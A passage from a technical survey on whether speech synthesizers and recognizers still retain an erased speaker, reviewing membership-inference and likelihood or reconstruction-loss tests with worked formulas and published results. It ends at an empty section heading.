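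With r = 0, the AUC ranged from 0.835 to 0.994 across five systems on two English corpora, and from 0.70 to 0.88 on a Mandarin one. When the tester allowed one false alarm per 100 unseen speakers, the share of training speakers detected ranged from 5 to 83.5 percent. A tester can therefore detect that a model trained on a person's voice by using only recordings the model never trained on. However, these systems' whole task is to tell people apart, and their training directly rewards the pattern that the attack measures, so they are probably easier targets than a synthesizer.

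The loss-based experiments in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues, 2024) are closer to the test in question. The target was a speech recognizer trained on 300 hours of audiobooks. For the record-level test, the team took member and non-member recordings from the same training speakers, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing voices. For the speaker-level test, they compared training speakers with unseen speakers and excluded every clip the recognizer had trained on, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing clips.

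Using only the recognizer's losses, the test reached an AUC of 0.933 for recordings and 0.821 for speakers. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected 24 percent of the member recordings but only 9 percent of the held-out clips from training speakers. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that recordings are easier to detect because training minimizes the loss on particular clips without specifically accounting for who is speaking. Counting transcription errors worked about as well as the losses for speakers, with an AUC of 0.830, but much worse for recordings.

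These figures are upper bounds, because the team built the classifier on the same recognizer it attacked. With a separate shadow model of the same design, the speaker-level AUC was 0.815. With a shadow model of a different design, the AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.786, but the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms fell to 1.6 percent.

An average over speakers can also hide the speakers for whom an attack works well. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End to End Automation Speech Recognition Models* (2021) reports an attack whose overall accuracy fell to 52 percent, barely better than guessing, against a recognizer trained with strong regularization to discourage overfitting. The attack still predicted membership with a precision above 75 percent for 25.3 percent of the speakers, though some of them may have exceeded that threshold by chance.

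The strongest reported results are the least informative. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Tseng, Kao and Lee, 2022) studied four models that learn general-purpose representations from unlabelled audio. Its speaker-level test scores a person by the average similarity between the model's representations of that person's clips. An improved version, which learns the similarity measure, had an AUC of at least 0.9995 on all four models, compared with 0.83 to 0.94 for single recordings.

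But the clips of the "seen" speakers came from LibriSpeech's training portion, so r was 1. The unseen speakers came from LibriSpeech's development and test portions, or from another corpus. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) later separated LibriSpeech's training and test portions with an AUC of 0.998 from acoustic features alone, without querying any model. When Tseng and colleagues played the clips backwards, the speaker-level AUC stayed above 0.999. Reversed audio keeps the voice's overall sound, but also the effects of the microphone and the room, so the result can't establish that the models memorized the speakers.

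### A forgotten speaker in a speech recognizer

In the most recent of these studies, Ok and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recognizer on speech from 100 people and then tried to make it forget five of them. They also trained a model without the five. Their method, SAID, pushes the model's internal representations of each forgotten speaker's clips away from the centre of that speaker's cluster, while continuing ordinary training on everyone else. They then used a simple classifier to try to tell members from non-members by the internal representations of held-out clips.

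On the five speakers' held-out clips, the membership score was 60.1 percent for the original model, 52.7 percent for the retrained model and 52.6 percent after SAID. The gap was larger at the network's sixth layer, where the original model scored 75 percent and the retrained model 52 percent. In the early layers both scored above 80 percent, although the retrained model had never been trained on these speakers. Without the retrained model for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken those high scores for a trace of the speakers' training data.

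Gradient ascent left the recognizer unable to transcribe the five speakers, with a word error rate of 99.6 percent. Yet the membership score rose to 64.4, meaning the model had become easier to identify as having trained on those speakers.

Word error rates reported by Ok and colleagues suggest that SAID left some trace of the speakers, although they conclude that it removed them. On the five speakers' held-out clips, the rate was 8.90 percent for the original model and 11.05 for the retrained one, so training on these people had improved the transcription of their new speech by 2.15 points. This difference is counterfactual influence, measured in errors instead of loss. After SAID the rate was 9.55, so 1.50 of the 2.15 points remained. General quality doesn't explain the remainder, because the SAID model did slightly worse than the retrained one on eight unseen speakers (7.30 against 7.06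 percent). With only five speakers and apparently one training run per model, the remainder could be noise. Still, the error rates pointed to a trace that a classifier did not detect, and SAID had trained the model to rearrange the kind of representation that the classifier takes as input.

### The closest analogue in text

The most direct precedent for a likelihood test on a codec language model comes from text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, ask whether a language model was fine-tuned on a given user's writing when the tester has only fresh samples from that user. With m samples x₁, …, x_m, they compute

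T = (1/m) × Σ log [ p_target(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ) ]

where p_target is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to a sample and p_ref is the probability under a reference model that was not trained on the user. Dividing by p_ref allows for text that any model would find easy. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, T is the reference model's average loss minus the target's. If the reference model had trained on everything except this user's data, T would be an estimate of the user's influence from a single pair of models.

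The team used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, so T also reflects what the target learned from all other users. The test therefore depends on whether users in the fine-tuning data score higher than users outside it. For a model with 125 million parameters, the AUC was 0.88 on Enron emails, 0.66 on news articles (with each website counted as a user) and 0.56 on Reddit comments. Even on Enron emails, the test detected only 4.4 percent of the training users at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

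Kandpal and colleagues also followed the loss during fine-tuning. It kept falling on new documents from users in the training data but rose on documents from other users. They call this user-level overfitting, because the model fits the users' habits as well as their particular documents. The test's AUC rose almost in step with the gap between the two losses. A larger model with 1.3 billion parameters was no more vulnerable on the news articles.

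The test is stronger when all of a user's documents share a feature. When the team inserted the same ten-token phrase into every document of some artificial Reddit users, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A person's voice is a shared feature, present throughout their recordings, which is a reason to expect the method to carry over to speech. But the Enron data had only 136 senders, and a large synthesizer may have trained on thousands of people.

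### Twins, double labels and ten-second speakers

Kandpal and colleagues prove a result that helps with cases where the definitions come under strain. Let α be a user's share of the training data, P_u the distribution of the user's documents and P_rest the distribution of everyone else's. If the target and reference models match their training data perfectly, then for a large number of samples

log α + KL(P_u ‖ P_rest) < T ≤ α × χ²(P_u ‖ P_rest)

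KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and χ² is a similar measure. The statistic can be large only if the user contributed a lot of data or differs a lot from everyone else. No real model matches its data perfectly, so the bound is only a guide for speech.

If a woman never contributed a recording but her identical twin did, the woman is not a member, and her own influence is zero. The model may still predict her speech unusually well because of her twin's recordings, and a loss test would then give a false alarm. A professional imitator could cause the same error for a celebrity. In that case, the imitator's recordings influence how well the model predicts the celebrity's speech. Counterfactual influence can capture this because it allows the training and test recordings to come from different people.

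If both twins are in the data and one asks for erasure, she is a member, but her recordings have almost no influence beyond that of her twin's. The model learns nearly the same things from the other twin's recordings, so P_u and P_rest overlap and the upper bound on T is small. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in text, where two nearly identical articles about stock options had memorization scores of about 0.036, while an unusual document in capital letters scored 0.65. A model retrained without her recordings would still predict her speech well, and so should a model after correct erasure.

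The same person may also appear under two labels, such as a narrator who reads some books under a pseudonym. Speaker-level membership is defined by person, so she remains a member if the developer deletes the recordings under only one name. Measuring each label's influence separately would be misleading, because deleting either set might raise the loss on her new speech by only 0.01 if the other set compensates, while deleting both might raise it by 0.08 (invented numbers again). A developer could in good faith retrain from scratch without the recordings under one label, and the model could still fail a speaker-level test. That failure would be correct, because the retrained model is a valid standard only if its training data contains none of her recordings.

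Finally, compare a speaker who contributed ten seconds with one who contributed ten hours. Both are members, but the ten-hour speaker's share of the data is 3,600 times as large, and for equally distinctive voices so is the upper bound on T. When Kandpal and colleagues reduced their artificial news users from 100 documents each to five, the AUC fell from 0.77 to almost chance. The speech results are less clean but point the same way. SLMIA-SR was weaker on the Mandarin corpus, whose training speakers had about 16 training clips each, than on an English corpus with the same number of speakers and about 95 clips each. In the experiments by Tseng and colleagues, the AUC of the basic speaker-level test on one model fell from 0.77 to 0.60 when its training data grew from 100 to 960 hours, which diluted each person's share. (Their text draws the opposite conclusion from these figures.)

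For the ten-second speaker, a record-level test on the original clip may be the only test with a realistic chance of finding anything. The ten people whom Kim and colleagues erased from Voicebox fall between the two extremes, with about 20 minutes of audio each. If a speaker-level test found no trace of them after the erasure, that would be weak evidence that the erasure worked unless the same test had detected them in the original model.

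## Likelihood tests on codec language models

A codec language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an auditor who can run the model can calculate the probability it assigns to a real recording. This probability is the recording's likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the loss that training reduces. If traces of an erased speaker remain in the model, that speaker's held-out recordings should have a lower loss under it than under a model retrained without the speaker.

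No one appears to have published a likelihood-based membership test on a codec language model for speech, either before or after an erasure. Cai and colleagues tested XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice 2, which both contain such a model, but their attacker gets only the finished audio, not token probabilities. The likelihood calculation is well defined, because developers perform it at every training step. Any estimate of how well such a test would detect a speaker has to come from results on text models, image generators and one generator of everyday sounds.

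### From a recording to a likelihood

To score a recording with VALL-E, the auditor first runs the recording through the codec, which returns a grid of codes with one row per frame and one column for each of its eight codebooks. Each codebook is a list of 1,024 entries from which the codec picks a code. Let c(t, j) be the code in frame t from codebook j, x the phonemes of the transcript, and P the codes of the voice prompt.

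The auditor then feeds the network the true codes instead of letting it generate its own. At each frame the network receives the phonemes, the prompt and the real codes of all earlier frames, and returns 1,024 probabilities. The auditor keeps the probability of the code that actually comes next. For the first codebook, Wang and colleagues multiply these probabilities using the chain rule:

p(codebook 1 | x, P) = ∏ₜ p( c(t, 1) | c(1, 1), …, c(t−1, 1), x, P )

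A second network handles the other seven codebooks, one at a time:

p(codebooks 2 to 8 | x, P) = ∏ⱼ ∏ₜ p( c(t, j) | all codes in codebooks 1 to j−1, x, P ), for j = 2, …, 8

This network predicts all the frames of a codebook in parallel, so it can't use one code to predict another in the same codebook. It receives the lower codebooks for the entire recording, including later frames.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the log-likelihood of the recording is

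Σₜ log p( c(t, 1) | … ) + Σⱼ Σₜ log p( c(t, j) | … )

Scoring takes much less computation than synthesis because the true codes are all available in advance. The first network needs one pass instead of one per frame, and the second needs seven.

The transcript also affects the likelihood, because a wrong phoneme makes the correct codes look improbable. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on transcripts from a speech recognizer, so an auditor should probably use a recognizer to transcribe every speaker's test recordings.

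### Why the total depends on the factorisation

The total also depends on the model's factorisation, which is the order and grouping in which it predicts the codes. Suppose a codec produces two codes per frame, each 0 or 1, and the two are always equal, with 00 and 11 equally common. A perfectly trained model that predicts the codes one after the other gives each frame a probability of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A perfectly trained model that predicts both at once can't use one code to predict the other, so it gives each frame a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, a loss of 1.39 nats.

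*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's music generator MusicGen, explains when a model can match the true distribution of audio codes. It can do so exactly if it flattens all the codes into one sequence and predicts them one at a time. If it predicts several codes in parallel, it can do so only if those codes are independent given the earlier ones, which they generally aren't, because each codebook encodes the error left by the one before.

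Developers accept this inexactness because it saves time. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) explains that generating a flattened clip of N frames with Q codebooks takes N × Q steps. MusicGen uses four codebooks at 50 frames a second, so 30 seconds of music would take 6,000 steps if flattened. MusicGen needs only about 1,500 because it predicts up to four codes per step, with each codebook one frame behind the previous one. The tutorial also covers masked models, which start with every code hidden and fill in the ones they are most confident about over several rounds. Their loss on a recording depends on which codes the auditor hides.

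A single set of weights can give a recording two different likelihoods, depending on how the text and speech tokens are arranged. Du and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2's language model on two arrangements of the same data. The first puts the full text before the speech tokens. The second is meant for live conversation and follows every five text tokens with 15 speech tokens, so the model predicts the start of the speech without the end of the sentence as input.

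An auditor therefore can't compare VALL-E's total with that of MusicGen or any other model of a different design. The erased model and the retrained model must share a codec and a factorisation, and the auditor must give both the same text and prompt.

### The loss on a three-second clip

VALL-E represents three seconds of audio as 225 frames containing 1,800 codes in total. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 1,024 possible codes would have a loss of ln 1,024, or about 6.93 nats, per code. The table below continues the example of the invented narrator, whose held-out clips had a loss of 4.14 after the erasure and 4.20 under models trained without her. Here, those figures are losses on the first codebook, and the losses on the other codebooks are also invented.

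| Codes (invented losses) | Number | Loss per code after the erasure | Loss per code, trained without her | Difference over the whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook 1 | 225 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 13.5 nats |
| Codebooks 2 to 8 | 1,575 | 5.60 | 5.61 | 15.75 nats |
| All | 1,800 | 5.418 | 5.434 | 29.25 nats |

On the first codebook alone, the erased model assigns the clip a probability about 730,000 times (e to the power 13.5) as high as the other model does. This is a difference of only 0.06 nats per code, much smaller than the differences between clips. If the loss per code has a standard deviation of 0.30 nats across clips, this difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. An auditor who had no retrained model and compared single clips of the narrator with clips of equally predictable unseen speakers would then get an AUC of about 0.56. Averaging over many clips would reduce the random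 variation.

Pooling the codebooks weakens the signal further in this example, from a difference of 0.06 per code to 0.016, because seven-eighths of the codes come from the later codebooks. A speaker's trace may well be concentrated in the first codebook, but nobody has measured this, so it seems sensible to report the loss for each codebook separately.

At 4.14 nats per code, the 225 codes of the first codebook have a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁵, so the model would never produce the clip by chance. A low absolute probability isn't evidence against a trace of the clip in the model, as *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows for text. The study compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, a text model from Meta, gives to 50-token passages from books with those it gives to passages from matched books outside its training data. For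 some books, a probability of 10⁻²⁷ was high enough to indicate memorization, even though no one could get the model to output such a passage by sampling. An auditor of a suppressed voice is similarly looking for something in the weights that may never appear in the output.

### Scores built from the token probabilities

The simplest score is the mean negative log-likelihood, which is the total loss divided by the number of tokens. Studies of text models often report its exponential, called perplexity.

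Min-K% averages the loss over only the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities. If ten tokens have losses of 1.2, 0.8, 6.1, 2.0, 3.5, 1.9, 7.3, 2.4, 1.1 and 3.7, the mean is 3.0, but the Min-20% score is 6.7, the average of the two highest losses, 7.3 and 6.1. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ICAS* that the method assumes a text from the training data is less likely to contain extremely improbable tokens.

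Min-K%++ first adjusts each token for the model's uncertainty at that position:

z = (log p(true token) − μ) / σ

*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) defines μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at that position, and the score as the average z of the lowest K percent of tokens. Standardizing matters because a probability of 0.05 is low where the model gives nearly all the probability to another token, but may be the highest available where it spreads probability over hundreds of tokens. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) describes μ and σ as coming from the preceding tokens instead, so two papers may report different quantities under the same name.

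Both Min-K% scores are better suited to detecting memorized recordings than familiar voices. A clip's least probable tokens likely reflect its oddities, which a model can predict only if it has memorized that clip. A familiar voice probably has a small effect on many tokens, in which case the plain mean over all tokens would capture it better, though nobody has checked this on speech.

Other scores correct for text that any model would predict well. The ratio that Kandpal and colleagues used for writers does this with a reference model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes several scores that need only the target model and an altered copy of the text, such as a lowercase version or a paraphrase. A speech version could shift the pitch of a recording to change the voice but keep the words. The drop in likelihood would then depend partly on how well the model predicts the original voice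 and partly on how unnatural the shifted audio is.

### How a voice prompt can hide a trace

An auditor who gives the model a voice prompt supplies much of the information that the test is supposed to find in the weights. Wang and colleagues found that when VALL-E's second network received only the transcript and the true codes of the first codebook, its output had a speaker similarity score of 0.541. Adding a voice prompt raised the score to 0.732. A model that has never trained on the person can learn a lot about the voice from a few seconds of audio, so the difference between it and an erased model may almost disappear.

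Cooper and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version with text. They told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open text model, to repeat a passage that was already in the prompt, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others. It repeated both kinds at the same rate, so its success on the training passages was no evidence of memorization. A voice prompt doesn't contain the whole answer, so the difference between training and non-training data may shrink without vanishing.

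Leaving out the prompt only partly solves the problem. Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E's first network without a separate prompt, so any opening stretch of a recording serves as the prompt for the rest. Any advantage from earlier training on the speaker should be largest at the start of a clip, before the network has received much of the voice. An auditor could therefore score only the first second, or 75 codes, of many clips. CAMIA, one of the tests that Proboszcz and colleagues tried, includes a related measure, how fast the loss falls over a sequence. If the model retains a trace of the voice, its loss should start lower and fall less.

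A more direct approach is to score each recording with and without the speaker's own voice prompt:

gain = (loss per code without a prompt) − (loss per code with the speaker's own prompt)

The next table gives invented losses for three models.

| Model (invented losses) | No prompt | Own prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without her | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.30 |
| Trace remains, voice not suppressed | 4.14 | 3.90 | 0.24 |
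| Trace remains, voice suppressed | 4.14 | 4.40 | −0.26 |

The first two models have the same loss with the prompt, so a test that always used a prompt would find no difference between them. Their gains differ because the prompt adds less when a model already has information about the voice. But a trace could also increase the gain, if the model had learned in training how this person speaks in ways that a short prompt reveals only indirectly. Since nobody knows which effect would be larger, an auditor should report the loss with and without the prompt, not just the gain.

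The gain is negative for a model that has learned to respond to the speaker's prompt in another voice, as Teacher-Guided Unlearning taught Voicebox to do, because the prompt makes the model worse at predicting the real recording. A negative gain would be clear evidence of suppression, but not of a trace left by training on the speaker, because Kim and colleagues suppressed a speaker whose recordings were never in the original training data. The loss without a prompt is more informative, at least near the start of a clip. Later in the clip, the speaker's own codes could trigger the suppression and raise the loss.

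The auditor can also use another person's prompt instead of none, which keeps the amount of context the same. But each of VALL-E's training clips came from a single recording, so a change of voice partway through is unfamiliar and should raise the loss for every speaker. For the second network, the unfamiliar condition is having no prompt, because its training always included a three-second one. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for their no-prompt experiments, which an auditor of a finished model can't do.

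### The same comparison in image generators

The best results for such a comparison come from image generators that predict tokens. These models receive a class label, such as a breed of dog, and training also includes examples with the label removed. For each token xᵢ of an image with label c, Yu and colleagues calculate

score = log p(xᵢ | c) − log p(xᵢ)

and add the scores up, giving more weight to the tokens that score lowest. With the label or without it, training images and new images had similar log-likelihoods, but the difference between the two log-likelihoods separated them clearly.

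Kowalczuk and colleagues tested eight image models of two designs, VAR and MAR, on 10,000 images from the training data and 10,000 others. For VAR, they used a similar difference. On VAR-d30, the largest VAR model with 2.1 billion parameters, scores developed for text models identified at most 16.7 percent of the training images at a false positive rate of 1 percent, while scores built on the difference identified 94.6 percent. On VAR-d16, which has 310 million parameters, the two kinds of score identified only 1.6 and 3.1 percent. For the three sizes of MAR, which replaces the discrete token probabilities with a small diffusion network, they scored that network's loss on each token instead and identified at most 3.4 percent of the training images.

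These results show that an ordinary likelihood test can miss most of the membership information in a token model, but they don't show that 94.6 percent is a realistic target for speech. The test images were in the training data, whereas an erased speaker's held-out recordings were not. A label gives little information about a particular photograph, so a large gain from the label suggests that the model learned that photograph and label together. But a voice prompt produces a large gain for almost any speaker, as VALL-E's imitations of unseen speakers show.

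### What the likelihood leaves out

The codec discards most of the audio signal before the test begins. At 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, uncompressed audio takes 384,000 bits a second, while VALL-E's codes take 6,000. Much of what the codec removes is redundant or inaudible, but if it drops some detail of a voice, the likelihood can't reflect how well the model predicts that detail.

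CosyVoice 2 deliberately omits speaker information. Its tokens come from part of a speech recognizer and mainly encode content. Du and colleagues tried to train a classifier to identify speakers from the tokenizer's output, but the training did not converge, although the representations still differed visibly between speakers before they were converted to tokens. Removing the numerical summary of the speaker from the language model also hardly changed the output's similarity score (from 0.808 to 0.804 in Chinese and from 0.730 to 0.740 in English).

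A three-second clip gives this language model only 75 tokens, and their likelihood depends little on the timbre of the voice. It may still depend on the speaker in other ways, because the model also uses the prompt's tokens to imitate accent, rhythm and style. Cai and colleagues could still detect speakers when they had fine-tuned only the language model, though much less reliably. A normal token loss for an erased speaker would not show whether the flow-matching network still had a trace of the voice. Token loss has a similar limitation for XTTS-v2, because its decoder gets part of the voice from a separate numerical summary.

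The tokenizer, the program that creates the tokens, can also retain an erased speaker's influence. Du and colleagues trained theirs on 200,000 hours of transcribed speech. If the speaker's recordings were among them, changing the language model would not remove their influence on the tokenizer, and the token likelihood could not detect it because it is computed after the audio has been converted to tokens. Retraining the tokenizer without those recordings would remove the influence, but the same audio would then produce different tokens, so the old and new losses would no longer be comparable.

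### Results on large training sets

Likelihood tests have worked poorly on text models trained on very large datasets. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite several studies that found such tests to be of very limited use, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024).

Newer work looks for the signal in particular tokens or passages instead of the overall average. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* focuses on tokens the model gives a low probability. Cooper and colleagues found direct evidence of memorization in the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from that data, the model reproduced the next ten tokens verbatim 7.5 percent of the time. It did so about a quarter as often for comparable passages outside the data, where matches came from predictable text. Large text models therefore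 retain some of their training passages, but this is memorization of particular records, and a held-out recording of an erased speaker contains none of those records.

Research on audio is sparse. Dong and colleagues applied perplexity and Min-K% to models that take in audio and output text, so they scored the probabilities of words, not audio codes. The experiment closest to a likelihood test on a speech codec language model is by Proboszcz and colleagues, who tested AudioGen, a model that generates everyday sounds from written descriptions. AudioGen predicts codec tokens, has 285 million parameters and was trained on about 4,000 hours of audio. The team compared training clips with clips from the test split of the same dataset.

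| Score | AUC | Training clips identified at a 1 percent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.529 | 0.7% |
| Min-K% | 0.553 | 1.1% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.509 | 1.0% |
| Hinge | 0.544 | 1.4% |
| CAMIA | 0.519 | 1.4% |

Hinge measures the gap between the log-probability of the true token and that of the most likely other token. All five scores perform close to random guessing, so none is much use on a single clip. Min-K% has a slight advantage because the team reports its best result over five values of K. The team notes that the with-and-without comparison from image models would also work on audio tokens, but gives no separate result for it.

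Combining many clips helped. The team added up several scores for each clip, then used a t-test to compare the average total for suspected training clips with that for an equal number of clips known to be outside the training data. The difference became significant at the 1 percent level with about 900 ten-second clips, or two and a half hours of audio. An audiobook narrator could supply that much, but the ten people whom Kim and colleagues erased from Voicebox had only about 20 minutes each. A test on held-out recordings would presumably require more audio.

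This t-test is valid only if the two groups of clips come from the same distribution, which is never true of one person's recordings and other people's. With enough clips, the test would flag any speaker whose voice was slightly easier to predict than average, even if the model hadn't been trained on that speaker. A larger sample therefore can't replace a reference model or well-matched unseen speakers.

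### Training-set size and repetition

Proboszcz and colleagues attribute the weak results to the size of the training data. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) also reports that in earlier work on audio generators, tests on single clips performed close to chance for large models and better for smaller ones. The number of times a model trains on each recording should also matter, and this varies greatly among codec language models.

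The published settings give a rough estimate of how many times each model went through its training data. VALL-E trained for 800,000 steps on 16 processors, each handling 6,000 codes per step. If those are codes from the first codebook, the model went through its 60,000 hours of speech about five times. MusicGen trained for a million steps on 192 clips of 30 seconds each, so it went through its 20,000 hours of music about 80 times. AudioGen's near-chance scores may therefore be weak evidence about a model that repeats its data much more or much less often.

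The readers in VALL-E's training data contributed an average of about eight and a half hours each. Over five passes, the model trained on each recording five times but on the average reader's voice for more than 40 hours. A speaker-level test might therefore succeed where a test on single clips fails. However, in the speech recognizer that Teixeira and colleagues studied, single recordings were easier to detect than speakers.

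Larger models may be easier to test. Yu and colleagues found that detection improved roughly in line with the number of parameters, and Kowalczuk and colleagues saw the same trend in all three of their model series. But Kandpal and colleagues found no such effect for writers of news text, and their test is closer to a test for speakers because it used new samples from each person.

Likelihood tests on speech are most promising for fine-tuned models, where each speaker makes up a much larger share of the data. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their systems on 3,000 or 5,000 clips and could usually tell from the audio output alone which speakers had contributed. Someone with the weights of their XTTS-v2 or CosyVoice 2 models could score the same speakers by token loss and measure how much the probabilities add to the audio-only results.

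## Reconstruction-loss tests on diffusion and flow-matching synthesizers

Diffusion and flow-matching synthesizers such as Grad-TTS, Voicebox and F5-TTS have no token probabilities to add up, so an auditor can instead measure the prediction error that training minimizes. The auditor mixes a recording with a known amount of random noise, has the network predict the noise or the direction back to the clean recording, and measures how far off the prediction is.

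Researchers have tried reconstruction-loss tests on Grad-TTS and on several generators of music and everyday sounds. The tests work best when the training set is small. In all of these experiments, researchers tried to identify the clips that a model trained on. None of them compared held-out recordings of training speakers with recordings of unseen speakers.

### Measuring the loss on a recording

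The auditor first converts the recording to a mel-spectrogram, x, and draws a grid of random noise of the same size, ε. For a diffusion model, the two combine as

x_t = √ā_t · x + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

where ā_t is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest. The network receives the mixture, the noise level t and the text, and returns a prediction of the noise, ε̂. The loss is the squared error, added up over the whole grid:

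diffusion loss = ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

In flow matching, λ is the fraction of the way along the straight line from the noise to the recording, and the network predicts the velocity, x − ε:

x_λ = (1 − λ) ε + λ x

flow-matching loss = ‖(x − ε) − v̂(x_λ, λ)‖²

Suppose the spectrogram is a single number, 0.4, and the noise is −1.0. Halfway along the line (λ = 0.5), the mixture is −0.3 and the correct velocity is 1.4. If the network predicts 1.1, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Following the predicted velocity for the remaining half of the line gives 0.25 instead of 0.4, so the squared reconstruction error is 0.15² = 0.0225. The squared reconstruction error is always (1 − λ)² times the loss. Reconstruction errors therefore tend to shrink towards the clean end of the line whatever the model has learned, and an auditor who compares errors at different values of λ has to correct for this.

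A single loss measurement is unreliable because it depends on the noise draw. Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026), in *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, averaged 100 draws at each of 11 values of λ. That takes 1,100 network passes per clip, whereas Voicebox can synthesize speech in 16 steps. When comparing two models, an auditor can remove some of the randomness by using the same noise draws for both.

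### How the loss relates to likelihood

The loss is related to the likelihood of a recording but does not measure it. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* that diffusion training optimizes a bound on the likelihood. The bound includes a weighted squared prediction error for each noise level. Developers usually train on the noise-prediction loss without these weights, and many membership tests use only one noise level. One recording can therefore have a lower loss than another without being more likely under the model.

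A flow-matching model defines an exact likelihood. To compute it with the formula Le and colleagues give, the auditor would trace the recording back along the learned flow to its starting noise, take the probability density of that noise, and multiply it by a determinant that accounts for how the flow stretches or squeezes space. Three seconds of Voicebox's spectrogram contain 24,000 numbers, so this takes far more computation than computing the loss.

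The exact likelihood might not make a better test than the loss. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) found that image generators that use rectified flow (straight-line flow matching) assign higher likelihoods to visually simple images, even among images they never trained on, as earlier image generators do. The loss has the same bias. For speech, a clip with long pauses might score well regardless of who is speaking.

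### The single-draw loss, SecMI and the Proximal Initialization Attack

The simplest test fixes a noise level, draws noise once, and classifies a recording as a member if its loss is below a threshold. Duan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under an assumption about how training distributes the weights, thresholding the loss approximates the best possible membership test. For diffusion models, though, the random draw makes members harder to distinguish from non-members.

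SecMI, the test that Duan and colleagues propose, removes the randomness by using the network's own noise predictions. At any noise level, such a prediction also gives an estimate of the clean recording:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂(x_t, t)) / √ā_t

Mixing this estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions for a neighbouring noise level gives a deterministic step up or down. The tester starts from the clean recording and steps up to level t, reaching a point x̃_t, then takes one more step up and one step back. If the network's predictions were perfectly consistent, this would return exactly to x̃_t. The score is the squared distance by which it misses:

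t-error = ‖down(up(x̃_t)) − x̃_t‖²

Training images usually have a smaller t-error than new ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, SecMI reached an AUC of 0.881 with 12 passes through the network.

Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), a team that overlaps with SecMI's, reduced this to two passes in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*. Their method, PIA, relies on the fact that along a deterministic path the quantity

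(x_t − √ā_t · x) / √(1 − ā_t)

is the same at every noise level. The clean recording and one grid of noise therefore determine the whole path. For that grid, Kong and colleagues use the network's prediction for the clean recording, ε̂₀ = ε̂(x, 0). They mix it with the recording at level t and have the network predict the noise again:

R = ‖ε̂₀ − ε̂(√ā_t · x + √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂₀, t)‖

A small R points to membership.

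Grad-TTS treats the noise level as continuous. For such models, Kong and colleagues use a different score, which measures how fast the network would change the mixture as the noise level varies. Their derivation is doubtful because it drops a term that shrinks at the same rate as the term it keeps. The score still works in their experiments, though it is not strictly a reconstruction error because it does not compare a prediction with a known answer.

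### Results on Grad-TTS

Kong and colleagues trained Grad-TTS on a random half of the clips in each of three speech corpora and kept the other half for testing. Each cell in the table gives the AUC and then the share of training clips identified at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Normalized PIA rescales the predicted noise so that its average size matches that of real random noise.

| Test | LJSpeech | VCTK | LibriTTS (subset) | Network passes |
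|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-draw loss | 0.994 / 93.6% | 0.834 / 6.1% | 0.902 / 9.1% | 1 |
| SecMI | 0.995 / 94.0% | 0.870 / 14.8% | 0.939 / 19.7% | 62 |
| PIA | 0.996 / 94.2% | 0.878 / 20.6% | 0.954 / 30.0% | 2 |
| Normalized PIA | 0.993 / 95.7% | 0.881 / 19.6% | 0.934 / 44.7% | 2 |

On VCTK, PIA misses about four-fifths of the training clips at this false positive rate, despite its AUC of 0.878.

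These results are evidence about whether a recording was in the training data, but not about whether a speaker was. LJSpeech has only one speaker. VCTK has about 100, but a random split must put clips from nearly all of them in both halves. The non-members are therefore held-out recordings of training speakers.

The conditions also favoured the tester. Grad-TTS is an older design that takes no voice prompt, and the LJSpeech version trained for a million steps on roughly 12 hours of speech, so it must have gone through each clip more than a hundred times.

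Kong and colleagues tested whether a PIA threshold set on one model works on others. They split LibriTTS at random four times and trained a model on each split. They set the threshold to give a 1 percent false positive rate on one model, then applied it to the other three. The false positive rate there averaged 1.1 percent, and the test found 32.6 percent of the training clips. An auditor who can train a similar model on similar data can apparently reuse that model's threshold on the one being audited, although nobody has checked this for a model altered to erase a speaker.

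### Waveform models and larger sound generators

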